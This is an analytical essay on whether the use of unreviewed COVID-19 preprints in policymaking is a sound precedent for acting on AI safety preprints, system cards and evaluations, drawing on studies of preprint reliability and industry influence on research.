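# Where the comparison between COVID-19 preprints and AI safety evidence breaks down

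## What is being compared when AI safety papers are likened to COVID-19 preprints?

In early 2020, governments had to decide on masks, school closures and treatments for COVID-19 before scientific journals could assess the relevant research, so officials read, and often cited, papers that no journal had yet checked. Governments are now in a similar position with artificial intelligence (AI). Much of the research on whether AI systems might help someone build a weapon, break into computer networks or escape human control is only months old, and a good part of it has not gone through the usual scientific checks. The pandemic may be a precedent for acting on such research, depending on what the two bodies of evidence have in common.

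### The documents and how officials come to read them

A preprint is a research paper that its authors post publicly before peer review. In peer review, independent specialists report the flaws they see in a paper submitted to a journal or conference, the authors revise it, and an editor accepts or rejects the result. *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research* (Fraser, Brierley and colleagues, 2021) puts the usual time from submission to acceptance in the life sciences at about six months, and journals reject almost half of submissions, whose authors then have to try elsewhere.

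A preprint server is a website that posts papers without peer review. Its staff do only basic screening, for problems such as plagiarism or offensive content, and papers appear within days. The most important servers in the pandemic were bioRxiv, for biology, and medRxiv, for medicine. AI researchers mostly use arXiv, an older server that also hosts physics and mathematics papers. Most peer review in computer science happens at conferences rather than journals.

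Evidence on AI risk also comes from evaluations and system cards. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A tester might give a model a set of known software flaws and count how many it exploits. A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. It often contains the first evaluation results that anyone outside the company sees. The company publishes it without going through an editor, and it is not normally a draft of a paper that a journal will later review.

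Some company reports do circulate as preprints. A Bucknell University page gives two examples. Meta posted its technical report on the Llama 3 models to arXiv, and the paper on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, was on arXiv for months before *Nature* published it in September 2025. By then, other researchers had built on it heavily and treated it as established.

During the pandemic, preprints reached governments largely because scientists and agency staff searched for them. A London School of Economics blog post (LSE, 2020) describes how the virologist Christian Drosten searched bioRxiv every day and argued that, as an expert in the field, he could judge the quality of new papers himself. Politicians without his training could read the same papers.

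AI safety evidence reaches officials by more varied routes. They can read a system card as soon as the company publishes it, and some governments run institutes that test models themselves. Research papers also reach officials through public consultation. In the United States, an agency planning a new rule publishes a proposal, invites written comments from anyone, and must consider those comments before it issues the final version. Companies, universities and campaign groups use their comments to bring research to the agency's attention.

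### How much unreviewed research governments saw

Fraser and colleagues counted 30,260 COVID-19 preprints in the first ten months of 2020, about a quarter of everything published on the disease. Up to the end of April, when officials had the least other evidence to go on, the share was about 35%. Earlier epidemics produced far fewer preprints. Researchers posted 10 on Ebola to bioRxiv during the West African epidemic of 2014 to 2016 and 78 on Zika during the epidemic that followed, compared with 10,232 on COVID-19 across bioRxiv and medRxiv.

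The appeal of preprints was their speed. According to Social Science Space's *the pandemic has been a proving ground for preprints* (2021), posting a preprint usually took 24 to 48 hours, while publishing through peer review took 34 times as long on average, even though many journals prioritized COVID-19 papers.

Journalists and policymakers both used the preprint servers. Of the COVID-19 preprints on bioRxiv and medRxiv, 28.7% appeared in at least one news article, compared with 1.0% of preprints on other subjects. Fraser and colleagues also checked 81 policy documents on COVID-19 from the World Health Organization, the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and the UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, and found that 52 cited preprints. Preprints typically made up less than a fifth of the citations in those 52, so officials acted on a mixture of sources, and it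 is a little too strong to say that "governments acted on preprints".

In *Natural Language Processing to Assess the Role of Preprints*, Evans, Angelli-Nichols and colleagues extracted 600 preprints from two running series of US government documents on COVID-19. By the end of the study period, 81% of the preprints had appeared in a peer-reviewed version.

COVID-19 preprints also varied widely in quality. Early results from large randomised drug trials, including the World Health Organization's trial of repurposed antivirals, were among the preprints with the most news coverage. A paper on supposed similarities between the new virus and HIV was among the most tweeted, and its authors withdrew it within three days.

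The best count for AI so far covers papers cited in public consultations. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed rules or requests for information about AI from ten US federal agencies. The commenters cited research articles 4,451 times, and 1,867 of those citations (41.9%) were to papers that were still preprints when the comment arrived. Those citations covered 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5%) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The raw share of citations that went to preprints ranged from 26.4% for trade associations to 51.0% for civil society groups, but the differences between types of commenter were not statistically reliable after the researchers adjusted for comment length and the habits of individual organisations.

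Tran and colleagues suspect that many of the AI papers are too recent to have got through review, so the gap between 43.5% and the pandemic's 81% doesn't show that AI preprints are worse. Earlier estimates for computer science as a whole are higher. Tran and colleagues cite one of up to 66%, and *Everyone Else Does It* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites one of about 77%.

Another figure needs more care. Tran and colleagues report, from a study by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, that the citation of preprints in AI policy documents rose from 5% in 2015 to 40% in 2024. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (Suh, Bang and Han, 2025), which has the same first author and covers the same ten years, instead counted academic papers that cite at least one arXiv preprint, using papers found in the Web of Science index under the keywords "AI" and "policy". Suh, Bang and Han state explicitly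 that they did not study official policy documents.

Adding up its tables for the United States, Europe and South Korea gives 9 of 241 papers in 2015 (about 4%) and 1,338 of 3,478 in 2024 (about 38%). These shares are close enough to 5% and 40% to suggest that both figures refer to scholarly papers, not government documents. Some of those papers may not concern government, since "policy" is also a machine learning term for the rule by which a trained system picks its actions. So the rise is real, but it is weak evidence about what officials rely on.

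The same caution applies, to a lesser degree, to the 41.9%. The pandemic figures come from documents public bodies wrote, while the AI figure comes from documents outsiders sent to them. Tran and colleagues say they cannot tell what effect the citations had. They also mention Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text.

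But the 41.9% figure probably understates how much of the material was unreviewed. Websites were the largest category of evidence in the comments, ahead of research articles, and the website category can include technical reports and company blog posts. A system card would most likely be counted as a website too.

### A difference of custom

Medicine adopted preprints late and in an emergency. Fox's *What should press officers advise on preprints during a pandemic?* describes an older system, refined over many years, in which medical findings reached the public only after peer review and acceptance. COVID-19 overrode this system. On bioRxiv and medRxiv, 85% of corresponding authors with COVID-19 preprints were posting there for the first time, compared with 69% for other subjects over the same months. From mid-March 2020, both servers carried a banner warning readers not to treat preprints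 as conclusive.

News outlets used preprints less after the pandemic. *Stark Decline in Journalists' Use of Preprints Post-pandemic* (Alperin, Shores and colleagues, 2024) tracked 92 outlets and found that preprints made up 4.5% of research coverage in January 2021, when the pre-pandemic trend predicted 2.4%. By the end of 2023 they made up 2.1%, when the trend predicted 3.5%. Only arXiv was still mentioned as often as the trend predicted.

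Computing had no such custom to override. Zhou and colleagues interviewed 15 academics in AI and related fields, and nine described preprinting as a norm of their community. One recalled that a former adviser in biotechnology had not let her post her master's thesis. Suh and colleagues' tables show that 36% of American papers already cited an arXiv preprint in 2019. AI safety research follows the same pattern. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a survey of the peer-reviewed literature, acknowledges that it misses a significant part of the subject by leaving out preprints, because the work often appears first on servers such as arXiv.

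AI researchers have long practice at reading unreviewed work, whereas many pandemic readers had to learn in weeks. That experience could make AI safety preprints less likely to mislead their readers. But they could also be more likely to mislead, because nearly all AI papers appear first as preprints and the label no longer prompts readers to be careful.

The peer review that is supposed to follow a preprint is also under strain. In a statistics blog post, *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is*, Jessica (2026) relays reports that ACL, a leading conference on language processing, received more than 17,000 papers in its latest submission cycle, up from about 10,000 in the previous one. The journal TMLR went from receiving 500 submissions roughly every 60 days to 500 every 19. Jessica argues that as reviewing gets noisier, authors have more reason to submit sloppy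 papers and hope to get lucky.

Singh (2025) reports that since 31 October 2025 arXiv's computer science section has required proof of peer-reviewed acceptance for survey articles and position papers, though not for papers with new results. "Wait for peer review" is therefore weaker advice for AI than it was for medicine, because the review may take a long time and may not be thorough.

### From likeness to argument

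A search found no full published defence of the pandemic as a precedent for AI. Writers on AI policy more often cite nuclear energy to convey the stakes, or tobacco to warn about industry influence. A few mention COVID-19, mostly in passing.

The closest match is *Preprinting in AI Ethics*, an article in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* whose text dates from January 2024. It uses the pandemic to illustrate both the benefits and the risks of preprints. Early results can help governments respond quickly to a new situation, and sometimes the choice is between uncertain knowledge and no knowledge. But the article also mentions the preprint that encouraged doctors to give patients ivermectin without good evidence, and the HIV paper that fed conspiracy theories.

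Suh and colleagues are closer to the precedent reading. They say preprints became respectable during the pandemic because policymakers needed results fast, and they argue that regulators who wait for peer-reviewed work on AI may let harmful technology reach the public. They too list the confusion of 2020 among the risks. *Reproducibility*, a preprint on AI governance, gives a related warning that does not rely on the pandemic. It argues that rapid publication combined with weak scientific standards leaves policymakers with too much noise and too little signal, which makes it easier for industry to capture regulation.

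Nobody seems to have set out the argument in full, but its strongest version would go roughly as follows. In 2020, waiting for peer review would have led to deaths. Governments acted on unreviewed research alongside other evidence, and most of that research held up when journals later reviewed it. AI also develops too quickly for peer review to keep pace, and delay may again cause harm. Governments may therefore act on unreviewed evidence about AI as well.

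The conclusion is only that a lack of peer review is not, on its own, a good enough reason to set evidence aside when waiting would do harm. This can be true even if preprints are less reliable than reviewed papers.

An argument from analogy works only if the features that made the first case go well are also present in the second. COVID-19 preprints and AI safety papers both lack journal review, but that cannot explain why the pandemic research held up, to the extent that it did. Something else must have kept the errors in check, and the question for AI is whether the same safeguard, or an adequate substitute, is present there too.

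A difference between the two cases therefore weakens the inference only if the feature missing from AI affected how well preprints worked in the pandemic and nothing in AI serves the same purpose. The same test applies when the analogy is used as a warning. A bad preprint about ivermectin is a reason to distrust AI preprints only if whatever let it mislead people is also present in AI.

Critics of the comparison can point to four differences:

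1. Much of the evidence about AI models comes from the companies that make them, and those companies have a stake in the result.
2. Pandemic researchers could check their claims against deaths, infections and the outcomes of clinical trials, and AI risk research has little that resembles such a record.
3. A finding about AI usually concerns one particular model, which its developer may replace before a government has had time to respond.
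4. Large trials settled some of the pandemic's disputes about treatment within months, whereas for the gravest AI risks a decisive test may never come before serious harm does.

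## How well did COVID-19 preprints hold up?

The argument from the pandemic assumes that most of the preprints officials relied on were sound. Researchers have mostly compared preprints with the articles journals later published, which is a narrower test and easier to carry out. If the two versions match, peer review changed little, but the findings could still be wrong. Fewer studies have checked whether the findings were true.

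### What changed between preprint and journal article

The broadest early comparison is *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (2022), which covers 184 papers that appeared on bioRxiv or medRxiv and then in a journal by the end of April 2020. Brierley, Nanni and colleagues scored every meaningful change to the papers' abstracts. They found a major change, meaning a distinct change to a main conclusion, in 17.2% of the COVID-19 abstracts and 7.2% of abstracts on other subjects. Only one of the 184 abstracts contradicted its earlier version.

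Journals had published 4.0% of COVID-19 preprints by that date, so the 17.2% applies only to papers that got through review very quickly. Those papers may have been unusually good, or editors may have been hurrying more than usual, so the figure for COVID-19 preprints in general could be higher or lower.

In *Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints*, Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues (2020) identified 556 studies of interventions, from antimalarial drugs to lockdowns. They could compare versions of 139 studies, which had either a preprint and a journal article or several versions of the preprint. The abstract's conclusion changed in 24% of the 139. The results changed importantly in 21%, meaning an estimated effect moved by at least 10% or a result crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

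The 24% isn't directly comparable with Brierley and colleagues' 17.2%, because Oikonomidi and colleagues also counted changes in how certain the authors sounded. The most common change was to add a warning about uncertainty to a confident positive conclusion.

Many of the changes were not corrections of mistakes. A third of the changes in results came with a change in sample size, often because a study was still running when its authors posted the first version. The first version of a preprint on a trial of the antiviral combination lopinavir/ritonavir covered 44 participants, and 24% of those who took the drugs had adverse events. Three weeks later the preprint covered 86 participants and the figure was 35%. Both percentages could have been accurate when posted, but the authors had not told readers that the first results were preliminary.

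Authors sometimes revised their preprints before journal publication. The abstract's conclusion changed in 20% of studies between the first and latest versions of the preprint, and in 29% between the first preprint and the journal article.

Results from randomised trials, in which chance decides who receives a treatment, were much more stable. In *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles* (2024), Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues compared 109 preprints of COVID-19 drug trials with the articles that followed, typically about four months later. In 81 of the trials, every outcome they checked was consistent between the two versions. Nine had small shifts in an estimated effect, and in one trial the effect changed direction. No trial's overall conclusion changed.

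Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, studied 152 trial preprints from 2021. Journals had published 119 of them by October 2022. The conclusion about whether the treatment worked changed in only two of the 119, although 65 (55%) had substantial differences between the preprint and the journal article. In one of the two, a new statistical analysis turned a negative result into a positive one. In the other, the preprint claimed a benefit, but its authors withdrew it after finding errors in their analysis, and the journal article reported no benefit.

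The two studies' findings differ less than they appear to. Davidson and colleagues compared five outcomes, such as death and serious adverse events, and left out 13 trials whose preprints reported only interim results. Bai and colleagues also counted any secondary outcome or subgroup analysis that authors had added or dropped. When the main results differed between the preprint and the published paper, the effect size usually changed very little.

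Summaries of this literature can mislead for the same reason. Davidson and colleagues say that an earlier comparison of 67 COVID-19 studies, by Lisa Bero and colleagues, found only marginal changes. *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19* (Gehanno, Grosjean and colleagues, 2022) reports that in the same comparison, only 23 of the 67 studies had no discrepancies in their results. Both descriptions can be right, because most of the discrepancies were small.

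Trials are probably steadier because researchers settle much of the design before the results come in. Three-quarters of the trials in Davidson and colleagues' sample had registered their plans in advance, which leaves less for a reviewer to change. Much of the other research that officials used, such as estimates of how fast the virus spread, had no such plan.

A preprint's figures may change before journal publication even if its conclusion stays the same. Gehanno and colleagues traced 182 medRxiv preprints cited by COVID-19 articles in four leading medical journals. Of the 124 that later appeared in a journal, 54 had different data or conclusions from the version cited, including 18 whose conclusions had changed.

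Between two versions of a study of patients in New York, the sample grew from 4,103 to 5,279 people, and the odds ratio for hospital admission among people over 75 fell from 66.8 to 37.9. (An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in one group with the odds in another.) Old age remained a very strong risk factor, but anyone who had used the first estimate to forecast hospital demand would have needed to redo the forecast.

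### Whether guidance caught up

These comparisons don't show whether the changes mattered to anyone. The US study by Evans and colleagues, which gave the 81% publication rate in the previous section, is more useful here because they also checked what happened to the guidance.

They took their 600 preprints from two sources. One, over the year from February 2020, was the Department of Homeland Security's Master Question List, a regularly updated summary of what was known about the virus. The other, from November 2020 to September 2021, was a weekly COVID-19 report from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US workplace safety research agency. Software matched the sentences in each preprint's abstract with those in the published version, and the researchers judged whether the differences were significant.

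The researchers found that 105 of the 486 papers published in journals had changes that could have mattered to policy. The changes concerned how well treatments and measures to slow the spread worked, basic facts about how the disease behaved, and how well vaccines worked against new variants.

The researchers compared the 105 papers with the text of the guidance and judged that the changes in 44 of them affected the guidance, mostly on treatments and public health measures. For most of the other 61, the guidance was too general for the change to matter. In other cases, officials had conflicting sources and had already chosen the cautious option, so a change in one paper did not alter the recommendation.

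Only nine papers with policy-relevant changes were updated in the guidance. It is unclear from Evans and colleagues' summary whether those nine should be compared with the 44 or the 105. Officials caught about one in five of the changes that affected their guidance if the right total is 44, or fewer than one in ten of the changes that might have affected it if the total is 105.

The 44 papers are only about 7% of the 600, too few to conclude that preprints routinely misled these agencies. The problem came later, when the guidance did not reflect better information that had become available. The true number of missed changes may also be higher, because the researchers compared only abstracts and could not check the 114 preprints that had no published version. Their study is itself a conference abstract, so it gives less detail to check than a full paper would.

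Officials had no reliable way to learn that a preprint had changed. A preprint server should add a link when a journal publishes the paper, but medRxiv had no link for 53 of the 124 published papers in Gehanno and colleagues' sample. Searching by title could also fail, because 47 of the 124 were published under a new title.

Articles in the leading medical journals had the same problem. When these articles came out, 51 of the preprints they cited had already been published in journals, 33 of them at least two months earlier. An agency producing a weekly bulletin has less time per paper, so it could hardly be expected to do better.

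Some organisations did change their routine. *Methods to support evidence-informed decision-making in the midst of COVID-19* describes a rapid review service at Canada's National Collaborating Centre for Methods and Tools, which answered questions from public health decision-makers. Its staff at first worked only on new questions. As the evidence changed, they began checking the studies already in a review for new versions and changed results whenever they updated it.

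This weakens both the case for waiting for peer review and the case for acting without it. Review may improve a paper, but the improvement helps only if someone applies it to the decision.

### Preprints that no journal published

These studies compare preprints with their published versions, so they all leave out preprints that never became journal articles. That group may be very large. Evans and colleagues cite an estimate that journals published only 21.1% of COVID-19 preprints overall. Gehanno and colleagues argue that such estimates are probably too low, because they rely on links between preprints and articles, and medRxiv often omitted those links. In their own sample, 58 of the 182 preprints were still unpublished more than a year after nearly all of the 182 had been posted.

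Some preprints were unpublished because their authors were still waiting on a journal. Oikonomidi and colleagues wrote to authors about 272 unpublished preprints and received 123 replies. Of those who replied, 107 had submitted their paper to a journal and only five did not intend to. More than half never replied, though, and they may well have included more who had given up on publication.

The missing preprints may be worse than the ones researchers could check, and Bai and colleagues found some evidence that they are. Trials with more than 1,000 participants reached publication at about twice the rate of trials with 200 or fewer. Trials with a low risk of bias, meaning few weaknesses in design or conduct that could distort the result, reached publication at about three times the rate of those with a high risk. Whether the treatment had worked made no clear difference. On this evidence,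 journals were filtering out weaker trials, and the comparisons above make preprints look better than they were.

Davidson and colleagues, however, found that published and unpublished trials had broadly similar basic characteristics. I still expect some filtering, though how much is uncertain. Bai and colleagues' analysis is the more direct test because it looked at size and risk of bias together.

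Officials also can't easily tell why a preprint hasn't been published. Journals don't announce their rejections, so a paper that three journals have turned down looks the same on the server as one still waiting for its first review.

### Agreement with a journal and agreement with the facts

Reviewers read the manuscript but rarely repeat the study, and often they don't see the raw data. If a sample was too small or unrepresentative, the published article will have the same flaw as the preprint. We should therefore expect the two versions to match closely if the preprint was sound, but also if the reviewers missed a problem.

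Sterian, Samra and colleagues, most of them at the Public Health Agency of Canada, studied preprints on mpox, a viral disease that spread internationally in 2022. For *An evaluation of the preprints* (2024), they followed 76 preprints from the first four months of the outbreak, 60 of which later appeared in journals, and graded the quality of 25 preprint-article pairs. Quality changed little between versions, but most of the papers were of low quality in both, so the agreement between versions was no reason to trust the preprints.

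Peer-reviewed research on COVID-19 had serious failures too. *Publication rate and citation counts for preprints released during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports 33 retracted papers from the first year or so of the pandemic, including 13 preprints and 20 journal articles. These counts are not failure rates, since journals have more formal retraction procedures and a bad preprint may just stay on the server. They do show that acceptance by a journal did not guarantee that a paper was sound. Two of the best-known retractions were from prestigious journals, over doubts about whether the data were valid.

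Hydroxychloroquine and ivermectin gained support from early studies, including preprints, before results from large randomised trials were available. In those trials, hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients, and ivermectin had no worthwhile benefit.

Other preprints reported correct results early enough to be useful. Bai and colleagues cite the British RECOVERY trial, whose preprint on the steroid dexamethasone changed standard care before a journal published the result.

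Individual cases like these can't show how often preprints' findings held up, so the best way to find out is to repeat the studies. Marcoci, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, report 29 repeat studies large enough to have a good chance of detecting the original effect. Nineteen found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. In one of the other ten cases, the original study had found a correlation of 0.81 among 64 people, close to the maximum of 1. The repeat, with 700 people, found a correlation of roughly zero.

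About a third of the social and behavioural claims failed, although journals overturned the conclusions of only 2% of the trials in Bai and colleagues' sample. That failure rate can't be applied to drug trials or virology, but the contrast shows that a low rate of change in peer review can be weak evidence of a low rate of error.

*Hindsight2020* (Dobolyi, Sieniawski and colleagues, 2023) found a more reassuring result. It used software to compare about 600 statements from the December 2020 edition of the Homeland Security list with related claims among 13 million sentences from the year's scientific papers. Checking the apparent conflicts by hand left about 40 contradictions among 5,814 pairs of sentences, and the department's original conclusions very rarely changed.

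I would not read this as an error rate of under 1%. Some of the 5,814 pairs were not about the same thing, so they could not have contradicted each other. The department had been revising its list for most of a year, so it had probably removed some early mistakes by December. Later papers can also share an error with earlier ones.

The subjects of the contradictions matter more than their number. They included airborne spread, spread by people without symptoms, how infectious children are, contaminated surfaces and hydroxychloroquine. Decisions about masks, schools, cleaning and treatment depended on these questions. Most of the contradictions appeared between about 10 and 30 weeks into the pandemic, after many governments had to make these decisions.

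### How health agencies weighed preprints

Public health bodies had methods for judging research long before they faced so many preprints, and the better-organised ones applied those methods to unreviewed work. The Canadian review service appraised the quality of the material it used, including expert opinion. It normally ranked expert opinion as the weakest kind of evidence, but sometimes had to treat it as the best available. Because peer review had made so little difference to the quality of mpox papers, Sterian and colleagues advise agencies to assess preprints with the tools they already use for published studies.

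Agencies could also use other people's appraisals. Davidson and colleagues took their trial data from COVID-NMA, a continuously updated review of COVID-19 treatments. Its researchers worked in pairs, independently extracted results from preprints and journal articles, and rated each trial's risk of bias. Their software also alerted them when a preprint changed or a journal published it, updates that were often missing from the US guidance.

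*Reproducibility of COVID-19 pre-prints* (Collins and Alexander, 2022) searched COVID-19 preprints for signs of shared data or code. It found none in 67% of those on bioRxiv, 75% on arXiv and 79% on medRxiv. The search relied on keywords and will have missed some, but an outsider could probably criticise the methods of most preprints without being able to rerun their analyses.

Public criticism was also very uneven. Fraser and colleagues list 582 comments on one preprint, a survey of antibodies in Santa Clara County, California. Among the preprints that Oikonomidi and colleagues could match to a journal article, 92% had no comments on PubPeer, a website where researchers discuss papers. An agency might cite an obscure preprint that received no public review, even though a famous preprint might get a harsher review than any journal would give it.

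Christian Drosten suggested that a good enough expert in his field can make up for this by reading carefully. Marcoci and colleagues tested a version of this idea by asking groups of people to predict which claims would hold up in a repeat study. After discussion, experienced participants classified 61% of the claims correctly and beginners 69%. Since 19 of the 29 claims held up, someone who predicted success every time would have scored 66%. The participants were not specialists in every subject they judged, so the result doesn't refute Drosten, but it gives little reason to trust anyone's reading of a single paper.

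Comparing several papers seems to have offered better protection. In Evans and colleagues' study, a change in one preprint did not affect some guidance because officials had weighed that preprint against other evidence. Homeland Security staff compiled their list in a similar way, searching a huge literature for statements that several sources supported, and the list's answers were fairly stable.

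If that is what kept the errors in check, the pandemic is much stronger evidence for relying on a body of unreviewed research than for relying on any one preprint. The safeguard would also depend on having other studies to compare, preferably from people who don't all share the same reasons for wanting a particular answer.

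## Who produces the evidence, and what do they stand to gain?

Critics of the pandemic comparison say that officials in 2020 could compare studies by academics with no stake in the results, whereas AI companies produce much of the evidence about their own models. Their description of 2020 is true of most papers but much less true of clinical trials, which had the most influence on decisions about drugs and vaccines.

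### Who paid for COVID-19 research

Most COVID-19 preprints did not report trials, and companies seem to have had little involvement in them. *Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* (Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues, 2023) examined 329 preprints on disease prevention posted to medRxiv in the first nine months of 2020, about three-quarters of which concerned COVID-19. Roughly half of the preprints had no external funding, and most of the rest had public or other non-commercial funding, which leaves fewer than one in ten with industry funding.

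The first wave of COVID-19 trials was also mostly non-commercial. *Semantic and Geographical Analysis of COVID-19 Trials* (Tini, Duso et al., 2020) examined the funding of 519 trials listed on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main US register, in April 2020. Companies alone funded 62 of them (12%), compared with 32% of influenza trials and 23% of cancer trials. Companies and public bodies jointly funded another 52 (10%).

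By 2021 the share of trials with company funding was higher. Of the 152 trial preprints that Bai and colleagues studied, 57 (37.5%) had pharmaceutical funding. They counted trials that companies funded alone together with trials they funded jointly, which explains some of the gap and makes 22% the closer figure for April 2020. Vaccines probably explain part of the remaining rise, because 32 of the 152 preprints concerned vaccine trials. Tini and colleagues also warned that many of the early trials would never recruit enough patients, and an abandoned trial is unlikely to become a preprint. If companies completed a larger proportion of their trials than other funders did, their share of the results would exceed their share of registered trials.

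The most-cited trials had even more company funding. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena, Papamanolis and colleagues, 2023) examined the 600 most-cited trials of those years, 107 of them on COVID-19. Companies were the only funders of 24 of the 107 COVID-19 trials (22.4%) and 279 of the other 493 (56.6%). (The published table gives 43.4% for the second group, apparently because two percentages were swapped.) Companies funded, alone or jointly, 45% of the COVID-19 trials and 73% of the others. In both groups, company employees were the only analysts in about a fifth of the trials.

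Companies had a smaller role in pandemic research than in medical research generally, but governments still relied on trials whose sponsors stood to make a great deal of money. This weakens the first objection to the analogy, because officials in the pandemic also used evidence from interested parties.

People who relied on company-funded COVID-19 trials had some protection. In Siena and colleagues' sample, 92% of the trials funded only by companies had a public protocol, which sets out what a trial will measure and how, compared with 72% of the other trials. However, only one of the 303 company-funded trials had already made its underlying data available. Other people could also test a company's drug. Gilead makes remdesivir and had a stake in whether it worked, but the World Health Organization's Solidarity trial also tested it and three other treatments against standard care.

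### Who writes the research on AI safety

Academics also write most of the papers on AI safety, at least among the institutions that researchers have compared. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Six American universities produced 795 of them, and five large companies produced 383.

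But when Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. The true gap is probably wider, because the data lacked the citations to one OpenAI paper that other researchers had cited about 13,000 times. Academics therefore often start from ideas and tests that companies developed. A high citation count doesn't show that a paper is biased, though, and some of these papers introduced training methods that much of the field now uses.

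These counts leave out Chinese companies, universities outside the United States and government institutes. They also leave out system cards, where an official would usually look first to learn whether a newly released model can help with a cyberattack. The companies' share of the evidence about a particular model is therefore much larger than a count of papers suggests.

The line between company and academic research is also hard to draw. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined author affiliations in 58,687 papers on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that works with human language. Nearly 28% of the papers had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 the share was more than one in three. Only 2.7% had company authors alone, so nearly all the papers with company authors were collaborations. Bosten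 and Kleinberg count every company affiliation as a conflict of interest, which they define as a reason why someone's judgment might be less reliable, whether or not they act on it.

Readers of medical research can at least see most of these conflicts. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them. Bosten and Kleinberg found that the association behind the leading NLP conferences did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest.

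Industry's share of AI research is smaller when measured by direct funding than by affiliation. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that large technology companies funded 10% of papers at ten leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. The study relied mainly on papers' acknowledgements, where employees may not mention that their employer paid for the work. Its data also end in 2022, before most of the models that now concern governments existed.

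Tran and colleagues found that no type of commenter in public consultations on AI rules cited its own work reliably more often than another. They had expected companies to cite their own research heavily, because an earlier study had found this in consultations on public health. About half of the comments from businesses cited something the business had produced. Of the research papers that businesses cited, 15.6% were their own, compared with 40.3% for universities. More than half of all the self-citations came from 38 organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses.

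When businesses cited their own papers, 75 of the 117 citations (64.1%) were to preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. Tran and colleagues present this difference as a lead for further study. It is weak evidence about the main AI developers, because the number of citations is small and "business" in the data covers many firms that don't develop AI models.

### How a stake can change a finding

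Most of the ways a company can influence research don't involve fraud. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several of them, mostly with examples from social media. AI companies have similar opportunities to influence research, but these examples are not evidence that AI companies have used them.

A company can influence the evidence by choosing which questions its researchers study. Four Meta employees gave the US Congress internal documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data about children who used its virtual reality headsets. Meta said any deletions of data would have been to protect minors' privacy. If the employees are right, there would be no damaging results to suppress because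 nobody would have collected the data.

Strauss and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in AI research. They searched titles and abstracts for high-stakes topics in the everyday use of AI, such as misinformation, persuasion and medical settings, and found them in only 4% of company papers. They blame commercial incentives and a preoccupation with threats to humanity's survival. But the academic share was only 6%, so the whole field seems to have neglected these topics. Company research concentrated on training models to behave well and testing them before release. This work is more relevant to the risks of weapons, hacking and loss of control, so for those risks the larger worry is how companies run the tests.

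Testers must judge how much effort to put into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance. A model may fail a hacking test because it can't hack, or because the testers gave it poor tools, too little time or unclear instructions. A developer that hopes for a low score has less reason to keep trying after the first failure. Without cheating, its staff can stop when the result looks acceptable, and the report will show a low score whether the model lacks the skill or the test was poorly set up. When the same company measures a skill it wants to sell, such as programming, it has a strong reason to keep improving the setup.

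Drug companies can do something similar. Siena and colleagues note that industry trials are more likely to compare a drug with a placebo or a weak alternative, which makes the drug look better without anyone altering a result.

Statistical choices can have the same effect. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare two sets of studies involving Meta. In research on whether its platform improved well-being, the company's researchers treated a result as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. (A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least as large if there were no real effect.) In joint studies of the 2020 US election, the researchers used a stricter standard that adjusted for the number of comparisons. One of those studies found that leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6%. The p-value was 0.015 and the adjusted figure was 0.076, so the researchers did not count the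 effect as significant, though it would have met the looser standard. The stricter method is good practice, but using it only where a finding might be embarrassing biases the evidence.

Companies can also report selectively. Facebook employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell after the platform banned several important accounts. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed, although some presumably have. A system card could omit results in the same way. If a developer runs 30 tests and describes 20, readers can't tell that the other ten exist.

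A researcher who finds something unwelcome may not be free to publish it. Technology companies generally require their scientists to sign non-disclosure agreements and get approval before publishing. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite the case of Timnit Gebru, a researcher who said in 2020 that Google had fired her over a paper on the problems of large language models. Academics who work with AI companies often need the company's approval to publish too, according to Strauss and colleagues. Officials also have fewer papers to compare, because Google DeepMind's public output fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. Strauss and colleagues, who found the drop, suggest competition as one reason.

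Funding can shape academic work without changing any researcher's mind. A company can give grants to scientists whose views and methods already suit it. Those scientists then publish more and advance faster than their colleagues, and the field moves in the company's favour. Everyone involved may be sincere, so looking for dishonesty may not reveal the funding's influence.

An AI developer controls who else may test its model and what information they get, so it largely determines whether anyone can correct its first result.

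### How large the effect is in medicine

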